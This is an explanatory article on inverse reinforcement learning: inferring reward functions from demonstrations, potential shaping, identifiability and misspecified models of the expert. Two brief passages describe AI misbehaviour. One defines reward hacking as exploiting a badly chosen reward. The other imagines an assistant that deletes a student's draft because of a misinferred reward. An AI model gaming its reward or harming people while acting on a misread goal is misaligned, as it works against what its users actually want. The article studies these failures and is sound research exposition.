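# Learning a Reward Function from Expert Demonstrations and Testing Whether It Captures What the Expert Wanted

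## What it means to learn a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an objective from behaviour. It starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing a task, and looks for a reward function that makes sense of the expert's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it and two reasons to infer a reward: to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. A reward that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for the other.

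### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the behaviour has to be learned. A state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. For a car in city traffic, position, heading and speed may be enough. An action is something the agent can do in a state. After each action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, which is sometimes random. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and a demonstration is an expert's written answer.

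What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards along a trajectory with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It sets how much future rewards count, and a value below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when a task has no end (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return, usually by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the reward and the new state, and adjusts its policy.

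As a toy example, a robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and can press "left" or "right". Pressing "left" in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Arriving at cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ = 0.9. From cell 1, the robot needs four presses of "right" and receives the reward on the fourth, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it takes one step back along the way, it needs six presses and the return drops to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Because delay lowers the return, "right" is the best action in every cell. The expert knows all this, but the learner has only recordings of a robot pressing "right" until it reaches the end. In every demonstration, cell 5 also has a red tile on the floor.

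### Copying the actions

Demonstrations are needed only when the goal is hard to write down, as it often is. Gammelli and colleagues note that reward design is hard in practice and that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways the designer did not want. This is usually called reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, whether the reward is hand-written or learned.

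The simplest way to avoid the problem is to do without a reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the label, typically by minimising −log π(a | s) over all the recorded pairs. It needs no simulator and no trial and error. In the corridor, it produces a table with "right" in four rows.

Behavioral cloning's known weakness is drift. The recordings cover the good states the expert visited, so a small mistake can put the cloned policy in a state they don't cover, where it is more likely to err again. Dean Pomerleau ran into this in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van after training on a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the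 resulting error bound as quadratic. Intuitively, a policy can make a mistake at any of a task's T steps, and each mistake can lead to errors in up to T later steps, so the total error can grow with T² rather than T.

Drift alone is a weak argument for inferring a reward, because there are simpler fixes. The best known is DAgger, which runs the cloned policy, collects the expert's choice of action in the states the policy reached, adds these choices to the training data and repeats. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, also warns against blaming supervised learning as such. Supervised learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which competing reinforcement-learning methods failed, and the survey advises looking first at what the data cover and how deployment differs from training.

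### Why anyone wants the reward

The better argument for learning a reward is that it can still guide the learner when the world changes but the task stays the same. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the recordings. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes approvingly.

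Most IRL methods learn the reward iteratively. They adjust the reward's parameters to better explain the demonstrations, train a policy to do well on the adjusted reward, compare that policy with the expert, and repeat. This takes far more computation than cloning because each round requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

Learning a reward can be worth the effort when the reward is reused. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) learned a reward for each road segment from the recorded trips of navigation users. The best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a table of policies covering every destination needs on the order of S²A entries for S states and A actions, while the reward table needs SA. With about 200 million states, that difference makes the reward table the practical choice. The system can score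 every road once, store the scores and use a fast graph search to find each route. The learned reward improved route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In absolute terms, the share of driving trips whose route the system matched exactly rose from about 43% with travel time plus hand-set penalties to just under 50% with the learned reward.

A reward is also something people can inspect. Transport economists have long interpreted the weights in such models as trade-offs, such as how much money a traveller would give up to save ten minutes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) caution that a flexible reward can also capture things that aren't preferences, such as measurement error, congestion, or options that were never available. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because it is closed looks in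 the recordings like one who dislikes bridges.

The advantage that matters most here is re-optimisation. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 in the damaged body. A new policy trained on their learned reward scored 130.3, using a different gait in which the ant turns to face forward and crawls on its hind legs. This was a success for re-optimisation, but a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and policies trained on rewards from another IRL method scored barely higher than the copied policy.

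So a learned reward does not automatically carry over to new environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 100 expert trajectories in small random environments, then tested them in 1,000 new environments with the same true reward but different rules of movement. They measured the worst shortfall from the best achievable return, multiplied by 100. The shortfall was 15.05 for behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, 18.18 for a reward inferred from a single environment, and 3.15 for a reward inferred from demonstrations in ten varied environments in turn. When the training environments differed less evenly, the ten-environment reward did only slightly better than cloning (19.59 against 20.01), and the single-environment reward again did worse (24.36).

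These are tiny worlds with an idealised expert, but the lesson looks general. Many rewards usually fit the expert's behaviour, and only some of them lead to sensible behaviour in a new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) built an example in which a cloned policy behaves meaninglessly in a new environment, and so does a planner using an arbitrary reward that fits the expert perfectly.

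### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a method "recovers the expert's intent" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest is reproduction: an agent that optimises the learned reward, in the setting of the demonstrations, behaves like the expert. This can hold without the learner ever finding the expert's reward, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w·φ(s, a), where the weight vector w has length at most 1. For driving, the features might be speed, following distance and lane changes. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that policy π collects on average. The expected return of π is then w·μ(π), and for any learner π and expert π_E,

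|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖.

If the learner matches the expert's feature totals to within ε, its return is at most ε below the expert's, whatever the weights are. It therefore drives about as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even though nobody has learned how the expert would trade speed against safety.

A stronger claim is that the learned reward ranks outcomes as the expert would, including outcomes that no demonstration contains. In the corridor, suppose the learned reward gives 1 for arriving at cell 5, plus 0.1 for each move towards it and −0.1 for each move away. "Right" is still the best action everywhere, so a robot that maximises this reward reproduces the demonstrations exactly. But if the battery dies partway, an expert who cares only about arriving is indifferent between a robot stranded in cell 2 and one stranded in cell 4, while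 the learned reward is higher for cell 4.

The strongest claim is that the expert would approve of the behaviour produced by optimising the reward, both where the demonstrations took place and in changed settings. This is the claim that justifies saying a reward "captures the intent". A reward that gives 1 for arriving at a red tile assigns every trajectory in the original corridor the same return as the true reward does, so it reproduces the behaviour and ranks those outcomes perfectly. Whether it does better than a cloned policy in a changed setting depends on what changes. If the tile moves to cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 3, a policy optimised for the tile reward walks left, away from the goal, while the cloned policy, with "right" in all four of its rows, walks towards it. If the tile stays where it is and the wiring of the two buttons is swapped instead, the cloned policy drives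 the robot into the wall at cell 1, while re-optimising either the tile reward or the true reward gets it to cell 5.

(The claims do not nest perfectly. The reward with the bonus for progress misjudges strandings and still copes with swapped buttons.)

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and Tran and colleagues judge the transport literature accordingly. Testing a model on recorded trips held back from training measures how well it predicts trips by the travellers and on the roads in the data. Testing it in a new setting measures transfer. To show that a method recovered preferences, they ask for real interventions or for data whose true parameters are known. By that standard, the Google Maps result is strong evidence of reproduction on an unusually large scale, but little evidence about whether drivers would endorse the routes if tolls or closures changed the network. The ant experiment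 can provide evidence about endorsement only because the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves.

Which of the three claims need to hold depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of IRL. When IRL is a tool for imitation, it is not fundamentally important that the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as they help the imitation. When the aim is to understand what someone wants, the match is crucial. An engineer who wants a robot to repeat the expert's run in the same corridor needs only reproduction, while someone building an assistant to act on a person's behalf also needs ranking and endorsement.

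This distinction is easier to state than to follow. One reason people use IRL for imitation is that it can perform better outside the training conditions, and an engineer who relies on that depends on the strongest claim, perhaps without having tested it. The same thing happens in transport planning when planners take a model that forecasts tomorrow's traffic well and use it to predict the effect of a toll.

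The researcher first chooses assumptions about what the reward may depend on (cells, tiles, button presses) and how the expert's actions follow from it (the behavioural model). The researcher then fits the reward to the demonstrations, freezes it and tests it, commonly by checking whether it scores expert behaviour above other behaviour. Finally, the researcher trains a policy to optimise the reward and tests again, because training searches for high scores, including in situations the recordings never covered. In the original corridor, the red-tile reward does as well on the first test as the true reward, and its fault shows only when a policy pursues the tile somewhere else.

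## How much of the reward demonstrations can reveal

A wrong reward can fit perfect recordings even when no red tile is involved, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. This problem is called partial identifiability, and more recordings from the same setting do not solve it.

A reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by 3 also leaves the best policy unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another degenerate solution, which rewards the agent for doing what the expert would do and gives 0 for anything else, so optimizing it amounts to behavioural cloning.

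### Potential shaping

The most important source of ambiguity is subtler. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. Over a trajectory of T steps, almost everything cancels, and the additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has potential 0, or the task runs forever so that γᵀ vanishes, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence that term, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

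In the corridor, let Φ be the best return available from each cell: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5, where the episode is over.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right", original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Left", original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Right", shaped reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Left", shaped reward | −0.0729 | −0.1539 | −0.171 | −0.19 |

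Every correct step now earns 0, and stepping from cell 3 back to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. "Right" is still the best action in every cell. But the reward for reaching the goal has disappeared, and each reward now measures only how much worse an action is than the best action in that cell.

Whether this matters depends on how the learner stores the reward. If it stores one reward for moving from cell 3 to cell 2 and another for moving from cell 3 to cell 4, the robot can still reach the goal after someone swaps the "left" and "right" buttons, because "left" now takes it from 3 to 4 without a penalty. Cao and colleagues recount that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

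Now suppose the learner stores the reward by button press, as in the table. After the swap, "right" still has a reward of 0, although it now moves the robot left. To reach the goal from cell 3, the robot would have to press "left" twice, for a return of −0.171 + 0.9 × (−0.19) = −0.342. Pressing "right" forever gives a return of 0. The robot therefore walks away from the goal and pushes against the wall at cell 1, as the cloned policy did.

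The original reward also fails in this format. It gives a reward of 1 for pressing "right" in cell 4, which after the swap leads back to cell 3, so the robot would move back and forth between those two cells to collect the reward repeatedly. The comparison is cleaner if we swap the controls only in cells 1 to 3, so that "right" in cell 4 still reaches the goal. The robot then reaches the goal with the original table but still goes to the wall with the shaped one.

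Shaping also changes the scores of recordings that stop early, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. Suppose Φ is the cell number in cells 1 to 4 and 0 in cell 5. The best policy does not change, but the stranded robot from earlier in cell 4 again scores higher than the one in cell 2 (1.916 against 0.8, if both started in cell 1).

### The identification theorem

Shaping generates every reward that fits an expert who acts with a particular kind of randomness, but it does not generate some rewards that fit a perfectly optimal expert, such as the all-zero reward.

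The expert in question is entropy-regularised. It maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The soft Q-function gives the value of taking an action and then acting well, when randomness also earns a reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a], with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

The best policy is then π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), so mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. This rules out the all-zero reward, which would make the expert choose actions at random. If λ is known, it also rules out rescaling the reward, since a larger reward would make mistakes rarer.

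The theorem takes the dynamics, γ and λ as known. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies, for every state and action,

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the easy direction by guessing that adding the shaping term to r lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s). V(s) would then drop by the same amount, and substituting both into the equation for Q shows that the guess solves it. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is right. The policy stays the same because Q − V has not changed.

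For the other direction, take the logarithm of the policy:

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s).

This equation holds for r₁, with value function V₁, and for r₂, with value function V₂. The left-hand sides are equal because the two policies are the same. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the theorem, with Φ = V₂ − V₁.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one potential per state. The corridor has eight button-press rewards, and a noisy expert's policy provides only four independent numbers, so four remain free no matter how long we observe the expert.

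Econometricians studied this problem first, in models of people who choose between jobs or decide when to retire. The choices look random because the observer cannot see every passing influence on people's tastes. Kang shows that, under one standard assumption about those influences, this kind of model gives the same choice probabilities as the entropy-regularised expert. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that the data can determine the remaining utilities only if the analyst assumes the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden influences, and the present and future value of one reference option. If any of these assumptions changes, a different set of utilities fits the same data equally well.

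Demonstrations can't even reveal how much the expert values future rewards. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's result that any forward-looking model has a counterpart with a discount factor of 0 that fits equally well. The formula above shows why. If V is 0 everywhere, the compatible reward is λ log π(a | s), which is the logarithm of the expert's policy multiplied by λ. A method that returns this reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but learns only what cloning would have learned.

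Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous states and actions. They add a second kind of freedom in the reward, which can take any value in situations that never arise under the expert's policy. The red tile is an example of this second kind, because cell 5 never appears without a tile in the recordings, and its reward in that situation could be anything.

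### What the ambiguity costs

In the original environment it costs surprisingly little. Skalse and Abate prove that if the expert really is entropy-regularised, every compatible reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, as long as dynamics and discount stay the same. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also makes costly mistakes less often but gets no reward for randomness. A perfectly optimal expert reveals less. Its behaviour determines which policies are best but, outside trivial environments, not how the others compare. The noisy expert is more informative because the frequency of each mistake indicates its cost. (All of this assumes the right model of the expert.)

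The guarantees no longer hold once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in reverse. If the dynamics differ from those of the training environment in even a single state, some pairs of compatible rewards are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment, whatever the expert's actual reward was.

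The corridor shows how this happens. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Pressing "right" in cell 3 never leads to cell 2, so the reward table's entry for that event can hold any number. After the buttons are swapped, pressing "right" in cell 3 does lead to cell 2.

A change of discount factor does similar damage. Shaping with the old factor γ₁ looks, to an agent with the new factor γ₂, like legitimate shaping plus a leftover:

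γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

Since Φ can be as large as one likes, the leftover can swamp the true reward no matter how close the two factors are.

These are worst-case results, and they depend on allowing reward values to be arbitrarily large. In practice, a method returns one reward, often chosen with a penalty on large values, and it need not be the most misleading one. The theorems rule out a guarantee that the learned reward will carry over to new dynamics, but a method may still succeed. They do mean that anyone who expects a reward to carry over has to supply something beyond demonstrations from one environment.

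### Adding an assumption

The cheapest addition is to declare the reward of one action known in every state. In a classic economic model of when to replace a bus engine, the reference action is "replace", and the modeller supplies its cost. Kang gives the recovery in three steps for a reference action a₀ with reward 0. First, the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their soft Q-values. Second, the logarithm of the policy at a₀ turns into

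V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − λ log π(a₀ | s),

which has exactly one solution. Third, with V in hand, the same logarithm formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That's fair until somebody uses the reward in another environment. In the corridor, setting the reward for "left" to 0 in every cell matches the true reward, and the procedure returns the original table. Setting the reward for "right" to 0 instead forces Φ to equal the optimal value, and the procedure returns the shaped table that sent the robot to the wall. Both tables fit the recordings exactly, so choosing the reference action requires knowledge from outside the data.

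Another option is to let the reward depend only on the state, as adversarial IRL, the method behind the ant experiment, does when the reward is meant to transfer. This rules out most shaping, because γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] usually varies with the action. Under Kang's criterion, the data determine a state-only reward, up to an added constant, exactly when constant potentials are the only ones that make this term the same for every action in each state. The corridor meets this criterion, because the term is the same for both buttons in a cell only if they lead to cells of equal potential, and going through the cells one by one then forces all five potentials to be equal.

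A ring of six cells, where each press moves the robot one cell clockwise or anticlockwise, fails the criterion. The robot always alternates between odd and even cells, so adding 1 to the reward of every even cell and subtracting 0.9 from every odd one does not change its behaviour. The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false, since the expert may care about effort or fuel, which may depend on the action.

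When a task can end, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent would keep receiving it after the end. If the corridor robot gets an extra 1 per press only until it reaches the goal, never arriving is worth 10, while walking straight to the goal from cell 1 is worth about 4.2.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

More demonstrations help if they come from a different environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the expert has the same reward in both and the dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two are not enough when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one. With S states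 and A actions, these potentials would have to satisfy S × A equations with 2S unknowns, which is rarely possible when actions have varied effects.

The corridor with cells 1 to 3 rewired is a suitable second environment. Solving the equations for both environments together leaves only the constant undetermined, so recordings of a noisy expert in both would rule out the shaped table.

A deadline can replace the second environment. If the reward stays the same over time, the terminal reward is known, and the actions are varied enough, the change in the expert's behaviour as time runs out determines the reward up to a constant. Observing this change requires many separate demonstrations, because each one includes each moment only once.

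These results assume that the expert's policy is known exactly, which it never is in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations for the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The choice of environments therefore matters, especially because demonstrations take effort to collect. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations.

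Their learner is given a fixed list of environments and a measure of how random the expert is. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment expected to give the most new information. It measures information by how sharply the optimal policy in that environment would change with the weights. A change in the weights that amounts to potential shaping leaves the optimal policy the same, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it.

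The worst shortfall across the listed environments is guaranteed to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments listed. In an unlisted environment, a further error can remain from aspects of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. Extra demonstrations cannot reduce this error. Its bound grows with the square of the limit on the weights. Skalse and Abate set no such limit, so their result is consistent with this one.

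In the experiments, choosing environments helped more when those on the list differed unevenly. The ten-environment reward described earlier, which was learned by cycling through the list, had a shortfall of 19.59 in new environments. Choosing environments after an initial cycling phase cut the shortfall to 13.63, and choosing them from the start cut it to 12.63. When the environments varied evenly, choosing from the start made little difference, with a shortfall of 2.86 against 3.15 for cycling.

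The difference was larger in a set of 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals, where choosing from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all three goals but leave room to move, the expert wanders at random, which reveals that the remaining cells are all worth the same.

The version that did best skips the initial phase that the guarantee requires, so the theory doesn't yet explain its performance. The mazes and random environments are also tiny, and the expert in them is idealised. When the expert is a person, someone must be able to rearrange the environment between demonstrations, which is realistic for a driving simulator or objects on a lab bench but much less realistic for a city's road network.

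### Keeping every candidate

When no further data are available, the learner can keep every reward compatible with the demonstrations. For an optimal expert, these are the rewards under which no policy achieves a higher return than the expert's. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that estimating this set takes an impractical amount of data when there are many states, even if rewards and dynamics have a simple linear structure. They instead score each candidate reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward, rather than classifying it as compatible or incompatible.

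A candidate reward for the corridor might give the usual 1 for arriving, plus 0.05 for every press of "left". From cell 1, pressing "left" forever is worth 0.5 and the expert's route is worth 0.729, so the expert is still optimal and the gap is 0. If the bonus is 0.1 instead, pressing "left" forever is worth 1, so the gap is 0.271 and the candidate looks doubtful.

Checking candidate rewards one at a time is much easier than mapping out the whole set. In the linear case, the amount of data Lazzati and colleagues need to estimate the dynamics depends on the number of features and the length of the task, not on the number of states. But the all-zero reward still has a gap of exactly 0, and shrinking any reward shrinks its gap, so a small gap is a reason not to reject a reward but doesn't show that the reward is correct.

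Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same gap to build a set of candidate rewards, then train one policy to do well on all of them. They argue that fitting the data is the wrong goal. They define a task as a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and call a reward "task-aligned" if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. The expert must do well under such a reward but need not be optimal, so they keep every reward under which the best policy beats the expert by no more than a set margin.

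Training is adversarial. The algorithm searches the candidate rewards for the one on which the main policy's return falls furthest below the best achievable return, which it estimates by training a second policy on that reward. It then trains the main policy to do better on that reward and repeats the search.

Zhou and Li prove that the result is acceptable if the candidate set contains task-aligned rewards, if those rewards separate good policies from bad ones by a wide enough margin, and if some policy stays close to the expert under every candidate. Checking the first two conditions requires knowledge of the task that the learner lacks. In practice, they treat the margin for admitting candidates as a tunable setting.

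The method learned faster than standard imitation methods in small grid mazes, even with a single demonstration, and it also did better in mazes with different layouts. On four simulated robots, adding it to an existing method that learns from stored data raised the average score on three and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain was from 80.84 to 92.94. These results measure how well policies perform, though, and someone who wants a single reward to inspect or reuse later still has a whole set of them.

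### Deciding which differences matter

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the intended use of the learned reward part of the problem. The user specifies a loss for that use, and the method picks the output with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards compatible with the data. The remaining loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use.

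The remaining loss is zero for imitation in the original environment, because copying the expert's policy matches the expert's return under every reward. It is above zero for planning in the rewired corridor, because the original table and the shaped one favour opposite buttons in cells 1 to 3, so no policy can be optimal under both. If the loss is too large, the user needs other feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm applies only to judging how much better one policy is than another. When the desired output is itself a reward, the framework's safest choice may be incompatible with the data, much as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

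Before fitting anything, it helps to write down two rewards that would both explain the expert's behavior and ask whether the project could tolerate getting the wrong one. If the robot will stay in the original corridor, the original and shaped tables are interchangeable, and a second environment would be a waste of money. If the reward will score recordings that stop early, the choice of potential affects the scores, and someone has to justify it. If the wiring might change, the money should go to demonstrations under different wirings before more demonstrations under the same one.

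## Choosing a model of how the expert acts

The identification results above assume that the learner has the right behavioural model. For a human expert, the model is always wrong to some degree, and some kinds of error distort the learned reward more than others.

### Three standard models

Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of how the expert acts, which Skalse and Abate (2023) compare in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally.

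- An optimal expert takes only the best actions: π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(s, b).
- A Boltzmann-rational expert makes costly mistakes less often: π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/λ). A higher temperature λ means more random choices.
- A maximum causal entropy expert is the entropy-regularised expert of the previous section. Its choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form, with the soft Q-function in place of Q*.

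The two noisy models agree when there is only one choice to make, but over several steps they can disagree about which action is more likely. Suppose one door leads to a single box worth 1.1, and another leads to a choice between two boxes worth 1 each. With λ = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann expert picks the first door 52% of the time because the better box is there, but a maximum causal entropy expert picks the second door 64% of the time because choosing at random between two boxes adds an entropy bonus.

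Now take a single choice between A and B, and an expert who picks A 80% of the time. Under either noisy model,

r(A) − r(B) = λ ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39λ.

The inferred gap is 0.14 if the learner assumes λ = 0.1, 1.39 if it assumes λ = 1, and 6.93 if it assumes λ = 5. If the learner instead assumes the expert is optimal, the gap is 0, because an optimal expert who sometimes picks B must be indifferent between the options.

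Assuming the wrong temperature is often harmless. Villin and colleagues note that an expert with a different temperature behaves exactly like one with a rescaled reward, and rescaling does not change which policy is best. The temperature matters when somebody combines the learned reward with a quantity in known units. If A also uses fuel worth 1, which the recorded expert did not have to pay for, A is still ahead by 0.39 with λ = 1 but behind by 0.86 with λ = 0.1, and we cannot tell from the choice frequencies which λ is right.

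The noise can also be interpreted in two ways, as mistakes or as the effect of something the observer cannot see, and the formula is the same for both. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy that randomises generally can't be optimal, which is why the econometric models mentioned earlier attribute the randomness to factors the observer cannot see. On that view, the expert had good reasons for choosing B 20% of the time, and an assistant that always picks A overrides those reasons. If those choices were mistakes, the same assistant corrects them.

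### How people depart from the models

Human errors are often systematic, and no temperature accounts for those. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because the comparison is between 100 and 110γ on both occasions. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it. If people divide a reward t days away by 1 + 0.2t, the $100 is worth more to them than the $110 when it is available now (100 against 91.7) and less when it is 30 days away (14.3 against 15.3). Someone who knows they have this weakness may take a long detour to avoid a small temptation, and a learner that assumes a constant discount factor would infer that they dislike the place they are avoiding.

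Risk aversion also distorts the learned reward. Someone who takes a guaranteed $40 over a coin toss for $100 may dislike gambling, but a learner that assumes people maximize their average reward infers that they value $100 less than twice as much as $40.

If a commuter keeps taking the old road after a faster one opens, a learner may infer that they enjoy the old road, when they are really acting out of habit or have never heard of the new one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the second kind of error, where the learner is wrong about which options the expert considered. Skalse and Abate describe the effects of this error as catastrophic in some cases. People can also overlook options that they can see, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate these attention biases from behaviour.

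Mistaken beliefs are harder to spot. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner using a noisily rational model cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Correcting for the wrong bias is no safer. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

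The arithmetic is easiest to see with short-sightedness. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies two steps to the left, a prize worth 10 lies six steps to the right, and γ = 0.9. Going left returns 0.9 and going right returns 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90. An expert who plans only four steps ahead never considers the large prize and goes left every time. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert must make left at least as good as right, so

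0.9 × r_left ≥ 0.59 × r_right,

and the right-hand prize comes out at no more than 1.52 times the left-hand one, instead of 10 times. The learner has recorded a limit on the expert's planning as a lack of interest in the larger prize. An assistant that plans perfectly with this reward could still fetch the wrong prize.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulate this case in a grid world. In their simulations, a learner that modeled a biased expert as Boltzmann inferred the reward far less accurately than one that modeled the biases correctly. Some biases, when modeled correctly, even made the reward easier to infer.

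### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out exactly when a wrong model of the expert still gives an acceptable reward, assuming unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard if, in every state, the expert has some chance of taking each action and takes the best actions most often. The pattern of mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. The short-sighted expert fails this condition because the action it takes most often is wrong.

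The stricter standard is met only if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong about nothing except the temperature. Suppose mistakes are equally bad in two states, but the expert is more careful in the first, choosing the better of two actions 80% of the time there and 60% of the time in the second. A learner that assumes λ = 1 infers gaps of 1.39 and 0.41 between the actions, so it concludes that mistakes in the first state are more than three times as bad as mistakes in the second.

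The maximum causal entropy model also tolerates a wrong λ under the stricter standard, but no other error. It tolerates some other errors under the looser standard, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of them. The optimal model tolerates no error under either standard.

None of the three models meets even the looser standard if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, for the same reasons that a reward doesn't carry over to a new discount factor or new dynamics. This is a serious problem in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and an expert with mistaken beliefs is effectively planning with the wrong dynamics. There are exceptions when the learner knows more about the reward. For example, if it knows that only one transition can carry reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

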